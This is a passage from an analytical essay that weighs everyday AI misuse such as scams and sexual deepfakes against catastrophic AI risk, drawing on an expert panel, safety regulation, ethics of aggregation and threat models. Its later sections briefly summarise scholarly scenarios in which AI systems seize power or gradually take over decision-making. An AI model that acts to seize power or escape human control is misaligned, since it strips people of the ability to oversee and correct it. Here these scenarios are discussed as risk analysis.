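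The comparison between everyday misuse and catastrophe works the same way. Disagreements about epidemics that humanity would survive change the result by a factor of perhaps ten or a hundred in either direction. Anyone who includes extinction also has to decide which forecasters to trust and how much to value the distant future, and more data on fraud would not help with either decision.

### A panel of 272 experts

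A different approach is to ask experts to rate all the risks on the same scale. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this with 272 experts from 37 countries, most of them in universities and other research organisations. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

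The study covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts.

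Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between developers or states, and 12.8% for false information. These five risks also had the highest average severity. The first two overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either.

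With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to about 12%. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Fraud and scams was not one of the five, so its estimated chance of catastrophic harm was between 5% and 10%. That category also includes blackmail, plagiarism and humiliating or sexual images, so it covers much of what this comparison counts as distributed misuse.

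The panel thus rated weapons and cyberattacks only 1.2 to 2.4 times as high as fraud, whereas the gap in the basic comparison was a factor of 12. Much of the difference comes from how the study measured harm.

### What the panel meant by "catastrophic"

Harm counted as catastrophic if it exceeded a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. At $8.3 million per death, a million deaths are worth $8.3 trillion, 83 times the financial threshold. Eight other kinds of harm, such as a global loss of privacy, also had thresholds. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, told the experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. Fraud could therefore be rated catastrophic for financial losses alone, and the same label covered both $100 billion in scam losses and human extinction.

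A related problem is that the average severity scores treat the levels as equally spaced, from 1 to 5, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains. But the upper limit for financial losses is $10,000 at the negligible level and rises a hundredfold at each step, to $1 million, $100 million and then $10 billion at the severe level. A risk that is certain to cost $10 million scores 3. A risk with an even chance of costing nothing or $100 billion also scores 3, the average of 1 and 5, although its expected cost is 5,000 times as high. The scores can put risks in a rough order, but they don't measure expected harm.

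The scale is even harder to apply to fraud because it does not clearly separate one event from the sum of many. The experts had to judge how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years. If American losses to AI-involved scams stay at $8.2 billion a year, they will total $41 billion over that period. That falls in a gap between "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion. Worldwide losses of $33 billion a year would total about $165 billion. Experts could therefore consider a catastrophe almost certain if they added up all the scams, or almost impossible if they imagined a single enormous fraud.

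The experts' comments show both readings. One wrote that "AI financial scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which is the $100 billion threshold spread over five years. Another gave a 5% chance of severe harm and described a single event, in which criminals use AI to manipulate someone with access to a power grid or hospital system. Averaging such answers doesn't give the probability of severe harm under either reading. If six of the 93 experts who reported expertise in fraud had put the chance at 100% and the other 87 at zero, the average would be 6.5%, within the range the panel gave.

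After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts attributed to AI. One of them asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. Vasco Grilo made a similar point in a comment on Slattery's post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). Grilo suggested that if the probabilities would be much the same for harm from all causes, AI may not have increased the risks and may only have become associated with them. For fraud, the same question is whether AI caused the harm or was only involved in it.

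### How the panel compares with forecasting tournaments

The panel's estimates are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the higher figure and 2,000 times the lower one.

The gap exists partly because the tournaments used a much stricter definition, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths instead of one million. By the rule for heavy-tailed distributions above, an event 800 times as large is 800^α times as rare. That would account for the whole gap if α were between about 0.6 and 1.15. Nobody knows α for AI disasters, so the stricter definition could explain all of the gap or only a small part.

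The choice of experts may explain some of the rest. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some of the specialists volunteered through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they study. In Karger and colleagues' tournament, specialists gave much higher estimates than superforecasters for the same events.

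Forecasts with thresholds closer to the panel's are also lower than the panel's estimate, but by much less. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.5% a year if AI matched a team of virologists, or about 7% over five years. The panel's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is three times that, at 21.0%, but it covers many more kinds of attack, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count even if nobody died.

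The panel's experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years from each of 18 AI risks. Press coverage can oversimplify this result. The University of Queensland (2026) announced it as at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation because they did not ask the experts about the combined probability, and the same event could count under several risks.

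## Should one disaster count for more than many small harms with the same total?

Some safety regulators give one large accident more weight than many small ones with the same total death toll, but most surveys suggest that the public would not. The best reasons for giving extra weight apply to disasters from which society might never recover. They apply much less to an epidemic that kills 10,000 people, or even the 2.5 million in Righetti's scenario.

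### How regulators limit large accidents

Regulators often describe the danger from a chemical plant or a railway with an *F–N curve*, which shows, for each number of deaths N, the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. Suppose accidents at a plant kill at least one person once every 100 years, and at least 100 people once every 100,000 years. The curve then falls from 0.01 a year at N = 1 to 0.00001 a year at N = 100. A regulator can draw the highest frequency it will tolerate at each N as a line on the same graph, and check whether the plant's curve rises above it.

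The slope of that line shows how the regulator treats large accidents. A neutral line requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times as rare. The Dutch guideline for industrial sites was much steeper:

highest tolerated frequency = 0.001 ÷ N² a year

A Dutch safety formula tolerated an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, one with 100 or more once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 or more once in a billion years. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues write in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that the authorities first developed the formula for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas, then applied it to every major hazard site.

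The British criterion sets a limit for only one size of accident. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The Dutch formula would tolerate the same accident only once in 2.5 million years, or 500 times less often.

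HSE's figure marks the point where a risk becomes intolerable, and companies must keep reducing smaller risks wherever that is reasonably practicable. The Dutch figure was instead an "orientation value" from which local authorities could depart, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) by LPVL, a Dutch network of safety specialists. HSE's criterion is a single point with no slope, so it does not by itself show whether HSE would treat 500 deaths as ten times as bad as 50 or more than ten times as bad.

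HSE's other guidance is mixed. *COMAH Safety Reports* tells assessors to consider the possibility of many people "being killed in one go" when they judge whether a safety measure costs too much. But *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing improvements where the only concern is the possible size of an accident and no individual faces a high risk.

Dutch practice is also inconsistent. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that the industrial guideline gives extra weight to large death tolls, while the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences count every death equally. Jonkman and colleagues put the chance of a flood in the IJsselmonde area at one in 4,000 a year, with an average of 1,341 deaths. The industrial guideline would tolerate an accident with that many deaths only if its chance were below one in a billion a year. Moving a filling station is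 much easier than moving a populated region, so the gap probably reflects the cost of prevention more than any settled view about large disasters.

The Netherlands has moved away from the curve. LPVL reports that an evaluation found it a poor match for how officials and residents thought about danger. A new planning law replaced the old assessment with "attention areas", zones around a hazardous activity where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The law took effect on 1 January 2024, according to a minister's letter to the Dutch Senate, *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening* (2024).

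None of these rules transfers easily to AI. The experts forecast a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which is 15 times the frequency at which HSE calls a 50-death accident intolerable. But HSE's criterion covers one industrial site, while the forecast covers every laboratory and attacker in the world, so no single AI company is responsible for all of that risk. HSE also warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam.

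### Weighting deaths by a power

A simple way to give large disasters extra weight is to score an accident that kills N people as N^α. We choose this α, unlike the α in earlier sections, which described how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A thousand accidents with one death each score 1,000 in total, whatever α is. One accident with 1,000 deaths scores 1,000 if α is 1, about 4,000 if α is 1.2, and a million if α is 2.

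| α | 1,000 deaths at once, compared with 1,000 single deaths | 2.5 million deaths at once, compared with 2.5 million single deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.33 times as bad | 0.09 times as bad |
| 1 | Equally bad | Equally bad |
| 1.2 | 4 times as bad | 19 times as bad |
| 2 | 1,000 times as bad | 2.5 million times as bad |

The 0.84 comes from a survey about road accidents reviewed in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016). Its questions covered one to six deaths a year, so the figures for larger disasters in that row only show what the formula would imply.

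Small changes in α have large effects at the scale of an epidemic. If every death counts equally (α = 1), Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk is about 12 times as large as American losses to AI-involved scams. If α is 1.2, and the scam losses are treated as scattered single deaths of equal total value, the epidemic risk is about 230 times as large. If α is 0.84, the two are nearly equal. The choice of α can matter as much as a tenfold error in the forecast, and no experiment can determine which value is right.

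*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) argues that there is too little justification for judging an accident's impact on society by any function of the number of deaths, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it changed how Americans regulated nuclear power and what they expected from it. The Hugging Face break-in would also score zero for deaths, but it gave people a reason to revise their forecasts about AI agents.

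This objection does not always justify giving catastrophes more weight. The first few voice-cloning scams can reveal a method that thousands of criminals will soon copy, although the millionth carries little new information. A regulator who follows Slovic and colleagues would therefore ask both how many people an incident hurt and what it makes more likely.

### Reasons for extra weight

In an example that Rheinberger and Treich discuss, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three problems, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would give the first problem top priority, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population at the time, would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

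One disaster can count for more than many small harms with the same total because its survivors suffer too. A country that loses two-thirds of its people also loses most of its doctors, farmers and engineers, and many survivors could die without them. Rheinberger and Treich note that courts and insurers might stop working too. Some of this damage might be permanent.

Irreversibility and social collapse are good reasons to worry more about the largest disasters, because they cause much harm that a count of the immediate deaths leaves out. If an analyst included the later deaths, the lost institutions and the poorer future, the disaster would have a larger total than the scattered harms. These reasons therefore don't require giving extra weight to deaths that happen together.

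How much larger the total becomes depends on the disaster. Societies recovered from the 1918 influenza, which killed far more people than the epidemic in Righetti's scenario would, and in a much smaller world population. An epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would overwhelm hospitals and hurt the economy. Those effects could justify multiplying the harm by two or three, but it would be hard to justify multiplying by 1,000.

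Private companies also have weaker reasons to be careful about large disasters. A firm can pay for the damage from a small accident, but an enormous one would bankrupt it before it had paid in full, leaving others to bear the rest. Rheinberger and Treich describe compulsory insurance as one way to restore the incentive, although some disasters are too large to insure. This gives governments a reason to put more of their own effort into catastrophes, even if every death counts the same.

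### People who would never be born

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that human extinction would be far worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone. He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants could live for a very long time. Most people would rank the two differences the other way.

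Nick Bostrom puts numbers on this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lived for 100 years, the future would contain 10^16 lives:

1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

That is more than a million times the number of people alive now. By comparison, Rheinberger and Treich report that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion. He multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each, a figure he had raised to reflect the horror of extinction, but he still gave no value to later generations.

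People who reject the argument often say that nobody is harmed by never being born. On this view, extinction is terrible for the eight billion people who die, but the absence of later people adds nothing to the harm. The view also seems to imply that creating a future in which everyone suffers is not bad, since those people would not otherwise have existed. Its defenders usually add that preventing miserable lives matters even though creating happy ones does not, but they then have to explain why the two differ.

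Others accept that future people matter but doubt the figure of 10^16 lives. Humanity could die out from another cause soon after avoiding an AI disaster, or the long future could contain a great deal of suffering. Both possibilities reduce the expected value of survival, though only a very large reduction would make that many lives unimportant.

The argument gives no extra weight to disasters that humanity would survive. It applies to an AI-assisted epidemic only insofar as the epidemic might lead to extinction or permanent collapse. Righetti's central estimates of deaths don't include the probability of either outcome.

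### Reasons against extra weight

A person who dies in a disaster loses as much as a person who dies alone. If policy gives the first death more weight, it will sometimes let more people die. Suppose a government can either remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, or prevent three separate deaths. The expected death toll from the disaster is one. But with α at 1.2, the disaster risk scores 0.001 × 1,000^1.2, or about 4, while the three separate deaths score 3, so the government removes the disaster risk and lets the three people die. On average, two more people die than if it had prevented the three deaths.

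Giving large disasters extra weight can even make everyone less safe. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of everyone dying together. A new plan would instead give each person a separate two-in-1,000 chance of dying. The plan doubles everyone's risk, so any resident thinking only of their own survival would reject it. But with α at 1.2, the plan scores about 2.4 and the shared disaster scores about 4, so the plan counts as better under the formula.

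Some people would even prefer to live or die together. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four who must fly when one of four planes is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they travel, but if they fly together nobody is left to grieve for the others. The American president and vice president travel separately so that one crash can't kill them both. If each flight has a 1% chance of crashing, flying together gives a 1% chance of losing both leaders. Flying separately reduces that to 0.01% but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one.

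The two examples differ because a surviving vice president can keep the government running, while a surviving child cannot replace a family. So whether scattered deaths are better than simultaneous ones depends on what would be lost along with the lives, and a single value of α cannot capture that.

### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

*Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) proved that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with aversion to catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich describe a simple example from an experiment by Keller and Sarin. A health officer has a limited amount of serum for 100 islanders. If everyone gets the same dose, each has a 10% chance of dying. If only the 50 northerners get it, each of them has a 5% chance of dying and each of the 50 southerners has a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way.

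Take one northerner and one southerner, and assume that their risks are independent:

- With equal doses, the chance that both die is 10% × 10% = 1%, and the chance that both live is 90% × 90% = 81%.
- With unequal doses, the chance that both die is 5% × 15% = 0.75%, and the chance that both live is 95% × 85% = 80.75%.

The fair option has a greater chance of both extremes. This is true of any two independent risks with a fixed sum, because their product is largest when they are equal. Anyone who wants to avoid multiple deaths at a given expected toll must therefore prefer the unfair option. In the experiment, 52 of the 53 people chose equal doses.

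The conflict is greatest when one person is certain to die. A policy affecting 100 people could either sacrifice one of them or give each an independent 1% chance of dying. Sacrificing one person rules out a second death but puts all the risk on that person.

Keeney's proof covers only independent risks. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) argue in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this limits its relevance. In an epidemic, for example, one person's infection makes another's more likely. Making the risk more equal need not make large death tolls more likely if it also makes people's risks less dependent on each other, as better ventilation in the most crowded buildings might.

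An epidemic could threaten nearly everyone, while sexual deepfakes mainly harm women and girls. An AI company that moves staff from preventing deepfakes to preventing epidemics may reduce the chance of a huge death toll but leave women and girls at a high and predictable risk. Someone who cares about fairness could object to the move even if it reduced total expected harm.

### What people choose in surveys

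Most of the evidence suggests that people don't want to avoid large disasters at the cost of more deaths. If most people did, a democratic government might have a reason to go along with them. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results about risks to life. In thirteen, people accepted catastrophe, meaning that they preferred the option with the wider spread of possible death tolls or gave priority to preventing small accidents. Three show aversion to catastrophe, and three are mixed.

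When Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% favoured preventing large accidents. Slovic and colleagues found a similar preference among several hundred students, more than 70% of whom would rather reduce single-death accidents than accidents that killed 300.

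People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save exactly 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths. In a later study that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

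The studies that found aversion have not settled the matter either. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to choose between one certain death and a 1% risk of death for each of 100 people. A hundred of the 118 participants chose the certain death, but in a later version 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk. The other two results came from a survey of 22 senior French officials and a study about nuclear power. People fear nuclear accidents for reasons besides the number of deaths, including a lack of control.

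Fairness may explain much of the acceptance, because many participants disliked condemning particular people. People also struggle to feel the difference between very large numbers, so the step from 10,000 deaths to 20,000 may seem smaller than the step from none to 10,000. In Rheinberger's road survey, participants said planners should be held responsible for repeated small accidents but treated rare large ones as chance events. That attitude would be a poor guide to AI policy, since a developer can act to reduce both kinds of harm.

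Most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 people, and all of them were hypothetical. Someone who prefers to prevent 30 separate deaths on the Underground might answer differently about a virus that could kill millions. The surveys are good evidence against the claim that the public always wants large accidents to count for more, but they provide little evidence about how people would weigh disasters on the scale that worries AI researchers.

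### Can enough small harms outweigh a death?

Every method so far adds harms together. Some philosophers object that small complaints, however many people have them, should not outweigh one person's very serious complaint. T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes while an enormous audience is watching. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no individual viewer loses anything comparable.

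For AI misuse, this means that no number of scams that each cost the victim only $500 could outweigh one death. The answer is less clear for sexual deepfakes. They are usually less bad than death, but they can do serious and lasting harm, and Scanlon allows that numbers might count when the lesser harm is serious enough.

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argues that enough mild headaches can outweigh a death. Suppose one death is less bad than a million people each losing a limb, and that this is less bad than a much larger number of people each losing a finger. A chain of such comparisons eventually reaches headaches. Anyone who accepts every step must either accept the conclusion or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Norcross also points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet societies accept the extra deaths for many small gains in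 convenience.

Critics can reply that most drivers share both the convenience and the risk, whereas Jones gets nothing from the football match. This weakens the speed limit example but does not undermine the chain of comparisons.

On Norcross's view, the only question is how many scams equal a death. At the $8.3 million per death used earlier, it takes about 16,600 scams of $500 each. The same death equals 166 sexual deepfakes if each does $50,000 worth of harm, or 8,300 if each does $1,000.

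In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve defends a middle position, in which small claims can be added together only if each is strong enough to be "relevant" to the strongest claim on the other side. A smaller harm is relevant if a person could reasonably protect himself from it instead of saving a stranger from the larger harm. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. But a person may refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death.

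Most people would probably say that someone with a comfortable income must give up $500 to save a stranger's life. If so, Voorhoeve's view implies that no number of $500 scams on such people can outweigh a death. The answer could change for a person who needs the $500 for rent or medicine. A girl whose classmates would all see a sexual deepfake of her has a much stronger case for refusing to bear that harm to save a stranger, and if she may refuse, enough deepfakes can outweigh a death. Voorhoeve's view therefore supports giving more attention to sexual abuse than to small thefts, even when the dollar totals are the same.

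These grounds still don't justify dismissing fraud, because real scams are not all $500 losses and some victims, like Dennis Jones, have killed themselves. If one scam victim in 100,000 died this way, there would be about 150 deaths a year among the 15.1 million Americans in Gallup's estimate, and those deaths would count fully on all three views.

Nobody knows in advance who would die in an epidemic, which further complicates the comparison. If 12,000 expected deaths a year are spread evenly over eight billion people, each person's added risk is about 1.5 in a million. That is close to the one in a million that HSE treats as the boundary of a broadly acceptable risk to an individual. At $8.3 million per death, avoiding that risk is worth about $12 a year to each person. The highest survey-based estimate of AI-involved scam losses is about $31 a year for each American adult. An American adult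 comparing their own risks in advance might therefore reasonably want protection from scams first.

The result is different if we compare what eventually happens to people. Someone would die in the epidemic, and that person's complaint would be far stronger than a scam victim's. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends judging by people's prospects beforehand, but other philosophers think this gives too little weight to people who are certain to exist but cannot yet be identified. Views that rule out adding up small harms therefore do not automatically favour preventing catastrophe.

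### Tiny chances of vast harm

Maximising expected value also has strange consequences when probabilities are very small. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small he thinks the chance of a reward is, the mugger can promise one so large that the expected gain is more than what is in the wallet is worth. If Pascal always maximises expected value and sets no limit on how valuable a reward can be, he must hand over the wallet.

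Some critics see the same trick in arguments about AI catastrophe. If extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 lives, reducing its probability by one in 100 million saves 100 million lives in expectation. Almost any proposal to reduce the risk then looks better than stopping fraud, even with hardly any evidence that it would work.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below some threshold. The French naturalist Buffon had the same idea in the eighteenth century and set the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton suggests a far lower threshold for himself, about one in two quadrillion. With 10^16 lives at stake, a probability that small still amounts to five expected lives, so Monton's threshold would exclude very few arguments about extinction, far fewer than Buffon's.

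Whether a risk exceeds a threshold also depends on how people divide it up. A 1% yearly chance of an epidemic is 100 times Buffon's threshold, but the chance on any given day is about one in 36,500, which is below it. Someone who applied the rule one day at a time would therefore always ignore the risk.

Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that refusing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits leads to worse problems than acting on them. Most people would give up the certainty of saving one life for a 99% chance of saving vastly more. They would probably then accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more again, and so on. If each step keeps 99% of the previous chance, the probability falls below one in a million after about 1,400 steps. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must reject one of the steps, or deny that a series of improvements leads to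 something better.

Wilkinson also shows that people who reject such gambles may have to let their choices depend on facts that seem irrelevant, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. This is a serious difficulty, but some people will find it easier to accept than paying the mugger. The argument also doesn't establish whether a particular probability is well founded, and doubt about that is often the real objection to claims about extinction.

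*Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) raises the opposite worry, that maximising expected utility does too little to prevent catastrophe. The paper shows that this approach limits the share of total utility that society can sacrifice for prevention, and that the limit is lower for less likely disasters. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of destroying everything, sacrificing more than 0.1% of total utility to prevent it does more expected harm than good. Expected utility demands extreme sacrifices only when the possible loss can grow without limit, as it does in the mugger's promises.

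### Is 0.1% to 1% a year too small to count?

The objection to tiny probabilities does not apply to annual risks of 0.1% to 1%, which are above even Buffon's threshold. Over 50 years, a 0.1% annual risk adds up to about a 5% chance, and a 1% annual risk to about 40%. HSE sets a much lower limit for an accident that kills 50 people, one in 5,000 a year, and few people would call it fanatical to regulate chemical plants on that basis.

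The expected deaths from an epidemic are high even among people already alive, so the case for preventing one does not depend on counting astronomical numbers of future people.

But the estimates could be wrong. A quarter of the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey originally put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at one in 20,000 or less. One in 20,000 is below Buffon's threshold but far above Monton's. When forecasters disagree like this, researchers should look for better evidence about the probability, which nobody can do for the mugger's promise.

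A single safety project removes only a small part of the total risk. If a new filter removes one ten-thousandth of a 1% yearly risk of an epidemic, it lowers the yearly chance by one in a million. A funder who rejected the filter because this effect is so small would, by the same reasoning, reject all of 10,000 such projects, even if together they would remove the whole risk. If the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, the filter prevents 2.5 expected deaths a year, which the funder can compare with what the same money would do against fraud or sexual abuse.

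## Can many small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Many small harms could lead to a catastrophe if they left a society unable to cope with a crisis or correct its own mistakes. Researchers have described several ways AI might cause this. Evidence supports the early steps, but the later ones are mostly conjecture, and nobody has a well-founded estimate of how likely the whole sequence is.

To become catastrophic, distributed misuse would have to damage something that people depend on in an emergency, such as their trust in official warnings. Large total losses are not enough. The highest survey-based estimate of what Americans lose to AI-involved scams is $8.2 billion a year, about 0.03% of the country's economic output. Losses ten times as large would hurt many more people without threatening civilisation.

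### A weakened society and a final shock

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. In *decisive* risk, a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, causes the catastrophe. In *accumulative* risk, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does lasting damage.

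Her main example is an imagined 2040 in which deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, which erodes trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who have stopped believing what they see and hear cannot agree on a response, governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

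A blackout on that scale would be a disaster even in a healthy society. The argument for accumulative risk is therefore partly a claim about concentrated catastrophic risk, namely that small harms determine how much damage a large shock does and whether people can recover from it. If that is right, analysts cannot estimate the expected harm from everyday misuse separately from the expected harm from catastrophe.

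There is good evidence that failures can spread within one network. The loss of one power station can bring down others, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. It is conjecture that distrust, unemployment and surveillance would combine in a similar way across a whole society.

### Harms that make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, looks more closely at how the harms might combine. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another much worse, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth.

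Harms can do more damage together than they would separately. Suppose a country's emergency teams can handle 100 serious incidents a month. If a wave of cyberattacks and a wave of accidents each cause 60 incidents in the same month, 20 will get no response, even though the teams could have handled either wave alone.

Bales describes four ways in which AI could reduce a society's capacity to respond:

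- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience.
- Rich people can protect themselves from much of the harm, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is happening.

The strain of repeated emergencies is the best-supported way that many small harms could add up to a catastrophe. At the peak of the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity for anything else. Historians and economists have also linked inequality to instability, though AI's effect on inequality is still uncertain.

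From there, Bales sees three possible end states, and calls all of them speculative. A few people, companies or countries could gain lasting control over everyone else. Competition could push organisations to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow goals, until nobody is in charge. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier if society had already given them much of it and could no longer organise resistance.

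### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that involves no criminals. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, that dependence would disappear.

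Companies might replace workers with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs. Wages would then fall, so people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. The government might then tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem, but citizens would rely on the state for income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. If the state also used AI for policing and defence, it would have less to fear from protests or from soldiers who refuse orders.

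In the milder end state, people live comfortably but have little say over what happens. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

States funded by oil revenue offer some evidence for this argument, since governments that rely less on taxing their citizens can become less responsive to them. But workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through many waves of automation, so the argument depends on AI replacing human work far more completely than any earlier technology did.

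Fraud and sexual deepfakes play almost no part in this mechanism. A country could eliminate both and still lose control of its economy in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their argument is a reason to worry about gradual change, but it doesn't justify putting more effort into preventing everyday misuse.

### From a fake phone call to a failed emergency response

Everyday misuse can lead to catastrophe most directly by eroding trust. Scammers and abusers expose people to so many fakes that they stop believing genuine messages, and a government then cannot get people to act together in a crisis.

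| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI makes convincing fakes cheap and common | Strong, from experiments, complaints and surveys |
| People trust genuine calls, images and institutions less | Plausible, but Kasirzadeh and Bales argue for it without measuring it |
| Distrust weakens the response to a crisis | Plausible, but the size of AI's contribution is unknown |
| The badly handled crisis becomes a permanent collapse | Conjecture |

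Fakes could reduce trust. Suppose a bank phones a customer once a year about a real problem, and scammers posing as the bank phone her nine times. If she cannot tell the calls apart, each has only a one-in-ten chance of being genuine. Ignoring them all is sensible, but then she misses the real warning.

Suspicion of unexpected calls about a bank account is a useful defence, and it need not spread to the bank itself. A customer who hangs up and rings the number on her card avoids the scams and still hears about any real problem. Distrust does damage when people have no reliable way to check, or when they give up checking and believe only what suits them.

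Evidence that people are exposed to fakes does not show that they have lost trust. Gallup's figures on how often scammers target Americans, for example, do not show whether people trust their bank or government less as a result. The record on disinformation is also a reason for caution. Bales reports that AI-written text is roughly as persuasive as text written by people, yet disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to affect election results by early 2025.

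Even a small loss of trust could matter in an epidemic, where a government needs people to believe its advice quickly. Take Righetti's scenario, with a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. If distrust caused by AI fakes raised the death toll by 10%, the extra expected harm would be:

1% × 250,000 deaths = 2,500 deaths a year

At the $8.3 million per death used earlier, that is about $21 billion a year, more than twice the highest survey-based estimate of American losses to AI-involved scams. The 10% is invented, and at 1% the figure would be only $2 billion. But the example shows that indirect harm from fakes could exceed the money stolen, even if fakes never endanger civilisation.

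### Would society adapt first?

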